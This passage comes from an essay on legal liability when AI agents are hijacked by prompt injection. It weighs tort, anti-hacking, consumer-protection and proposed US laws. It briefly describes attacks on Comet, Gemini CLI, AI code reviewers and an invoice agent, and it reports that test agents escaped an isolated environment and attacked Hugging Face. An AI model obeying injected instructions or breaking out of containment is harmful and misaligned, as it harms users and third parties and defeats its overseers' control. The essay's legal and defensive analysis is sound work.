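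A patient whose tumour goes untreated because a model followed instructions written in a scan has suffered a physical injury, so the economic loss rule doesn't apply. The patient can sue a hospital or a software company even without having a contract with either.

### A safer design when nobody has a complete fix

Product liability may be the better claim for an injured patient. Courts used to apply it mainly to physical goods, and whether it covers software is still unsettled. Dickinson Wright notes that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against an AI chatbot company go forward.

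Courts in many states ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, another influential summary, a design is defective if such an alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Because the alternative only has to reduce the risk, a vendor can lose a prompt injection case if a different configuration would have made the harm much less likely, even if nobody knows how to eliminate the weakness.

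The disclosed attacks suggest several alternatives that a claimant could propose:

| Product | Safer design | Evidence that it was practical | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's tools that shrink pictures | Show the user the smaller picture | Google already had that picture and controlled the screen | Nobody watches many agents at work |
| Comet | Keep account pages closed while answering a question about a screenshot | Other AI browsers gave their agents fewer permissions | The assistant becomes less useful |
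| AI code reviewers | Read any image that a project's rules mention | The Ghostcommit researchers' detector ran on one modest graphics card | The test covered only 80 pull requests |
| Invoice agent | Block payments to accounts not on file | Ordinary software can do it | Suppliers that change banks wait longer |

Most of these attacks exposed data or money and injured nobody, so the economic loss rule could still defeat a claim. The table shows how a claimant would argue the design question if the same weakness caused a physical injury.

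The claimant has to identify an alternative design, and showing that a competitor's product did better isn't always enough. The Ghostcommit results suggest that Cursor could have had a safer harness, but an expert would struggle to say what Cursor should have built, because nobody knows which part of Claude Code produced its better result.

The model provider is harder to hold liable than the vendor. Under the same Restatement, a company that supplies a component is generally liable only if the component itself is defective, or if the company played a substantial part in building it into the product and doing so made the product defective. A provider that rents out a general-purpose model will argue that the vendor turned it into a payment agent. The claimant would have to show that the provider could have trained a more resistant model without making it much less useful. A company that sells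 both the model and the product, as Google does with Gemini CLI, can't argue that another company built the product.

California law makes some of this easier for claimants. Once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This makes sense because vendors know far more than their customers about what a safer configuration would have cost.

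A warning doesn't necessarily prevent liability for a poor design. The Restatement's commentary favours a safer design over a warning when the design is reasonable and the warning would leave a significant risk. Anthropic clearly advises running its security reviewer only on trusted pull requests, but a claimant could ask why the sample configuration didn't enforce this.

### Anti-hacking law

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. But it bars such suits over the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". The manufacturer could try to sue the thief under the Act, if anyone found the thief, but could not use it to sue the software firm for negligently designing the agent.

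Intent is another obstacle, because the Act generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Lawyers have debated this requirement since July 2026, when OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he wouldn't rely on the current Act for such incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that after several incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do.

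When an attacker hijacks an agent, the intent to harm is easy to show, but unauthorised access is harder to show because the agent often uses access it already has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search had not exceeded his authorised access. By the same logic, a coding agent that copies passwords from a folder it is allowed to read has not exceeded its authorised access, although the attacker who planted the instruction may have committed fraud.

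An agent may also need permission from the site it enters, not only from its user. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into Amazon accounts, even though the account holders had asked it to, because Amazon had not agreed. PYMNTS reported in June that the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, a business whose hijacked agent enters another company's site will find it harder to argue in its defense that its login was valid, though the other company would still have to prove intent.

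Two suits against OpenAI may test some of these laws. Dickinson Wright, a law firm, reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, and that Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. As the firm describes them, the cases concern OpenAI's own conduct and products, not an outsider's hijacking of a customer's agent. Rulings on what OpenAI should have foreseen could still help the victim of a hijacking.

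### When a company blames its AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company sued over harm from AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that the law covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system. In the invoice case, that means the model provider, the software firm and the manufacturer. The law applies even to a deployer that could see little of how the model worked.

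AB 316 helps the victim of an injection less than its breadth suggests. A hijacked agent didn't act autonomously, because it followed a thief's instructions. The software firm could still argue that it took reasonable care, that it could not have foreseen the attack, or that the manufacturer was at fault for switching off approval. The law also doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the economic loss rule still applies.

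A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterward. Barnes Law explains that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Correct information elsewhere on the site didn't excuse the error. The tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded about C$650 in damages. Its decisions don't bind other courts.

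Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss because the law makes an exception for people who reasonably rely on careless statements. That exception could also help customers misled by a hijacked chatbot. If a stranger's image made an airline's chatbot quote a false refund policy to other passengers, those passengers would be in much the same position as Moffatt, and the airline would have to explain why one person's upload could affect another person's answer.

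But nobody had tampered with Air Canada's chatbot. The airline had to take care that its information was accurate, and it had the correct policy on its website. If an attacker had supplied the false statement, the tribunal would have had to decide the harder question of whether the airline took reasonable care against attackers. A customer who planted the instruction would have no claim, since it isn't reasonable to rely on words you wrote yourself.

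The decision helps the manufacturer in the invoice case even less, because the manufacturer is itself the deployer, while Moffatt was an outsider suing one. The agent also made no false statement to the manufacturer. The manufacturer could use the Moffatt reasoning only if the software firm had made careless statements about the agent's safety and the manufacturer had relied on them.

### The Federal Trade Commission

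The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives customers if it promises security that its product lacks and the promise matters to their decision. Perplexity told businesses that the security they demand was already built into Comet, and a regulator could ask a company to prove that kind of claim.

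A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A person can hardly avoid text too faint to see, so a browser that follows such text while it has access to private accounts could meet this test. Google would have a stronger defense over the calendar theft, because users could have left the confirmation step on. The involvement of criminals doesn't protect a company. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel group over poor security after hackers stole its guests' card details.

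The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, spoke about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Ferguson resisted describing agents as actors that "break loose" and compared them to tools that do what someone tells them. He said that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, records later showed that the systems were following instructions. He also raised the possibility that the FTC could act against AI developers that keep data breaches secret.

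Ferguson did not announce a new rule, and the comparison with tools fits a hijacking badly. The records in the invoice case would also show an agent following instructions, but those instructions came from a thief who has disappeared. Hennis, who trains companies in AI governance, broadens the principle to control, so that the deployer answers for the access it gave the agent and the developer answers for the limits it said the agent would respect. This is more useful after an injection because it focuses on the companies that let a stranger's words reach the agent's tools.

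The FTC has continued investigating the industry, and in October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent AI security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even a successful FTC case might not compensate a victim. Private parties can't sue under the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's most convenient way to win refunds in court.

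### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would make companies answer for hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for the two groups it covers:

- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
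- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't build in reasonable safeguards.

Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations. The test for developers would be a large change, because the current Act rules out suits over negligent software design.

The senators were responding mainly to agents that break into computers without being told to, as OpenAI's did. Two other situations can look similar from outside: misuse, in which a criminal asks a model for help with an attack, and hijacking, in which an outsider takes over an agent run by an honest customer. A provider can try to prevent misuse by refusing dangerous requests, but this does little against hijacking, where the request may be as ordinary as paying an invoice.

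MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes the developer's test as depending on what the agent can do and the safeguards around it, not on who gave the order. The test could therefore apply if an image made a coding agent break into another company's servers. The operator's test fits a hijacking less well. The article reports that Hawley said users should be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. A business that knew about the danger and still gave an agent wide access might meet that description, but one that followed its vendor's instructions should not.

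The bill would probably not help with the invoice theft or most of the disclosed attacks. The payment agent was allowed to use the bank connection, and Gemini CLI was allowed to read the calendar. If the bill keeps the existing Act's definition of hacking, that definition may not cover an agent that misuses its own permissions.

The bill has not become law. On 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed. The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026), and the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed by then. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan AI laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress and a Republican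 the White House. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner formally introduced on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), comes closer to the problem of hijacking. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the June draft would forbid agents that act for a user to go against the user's directions or cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm. They would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records for the user. A hijacked agent would break the rule about directions almost by definition, and the records would help the user prove it.

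Hawley has also sponsored the AI LEAD Act with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, which would classify AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The bill's table of contents on congress.wiki lists separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to a "business or consumer", and a part on unconscionable limits to liability. These provisions could matter more to the manufacturer than anything in the hacking bill, because the manufacturer's main obstacles are the economic loss rule and a $60,000 cap.
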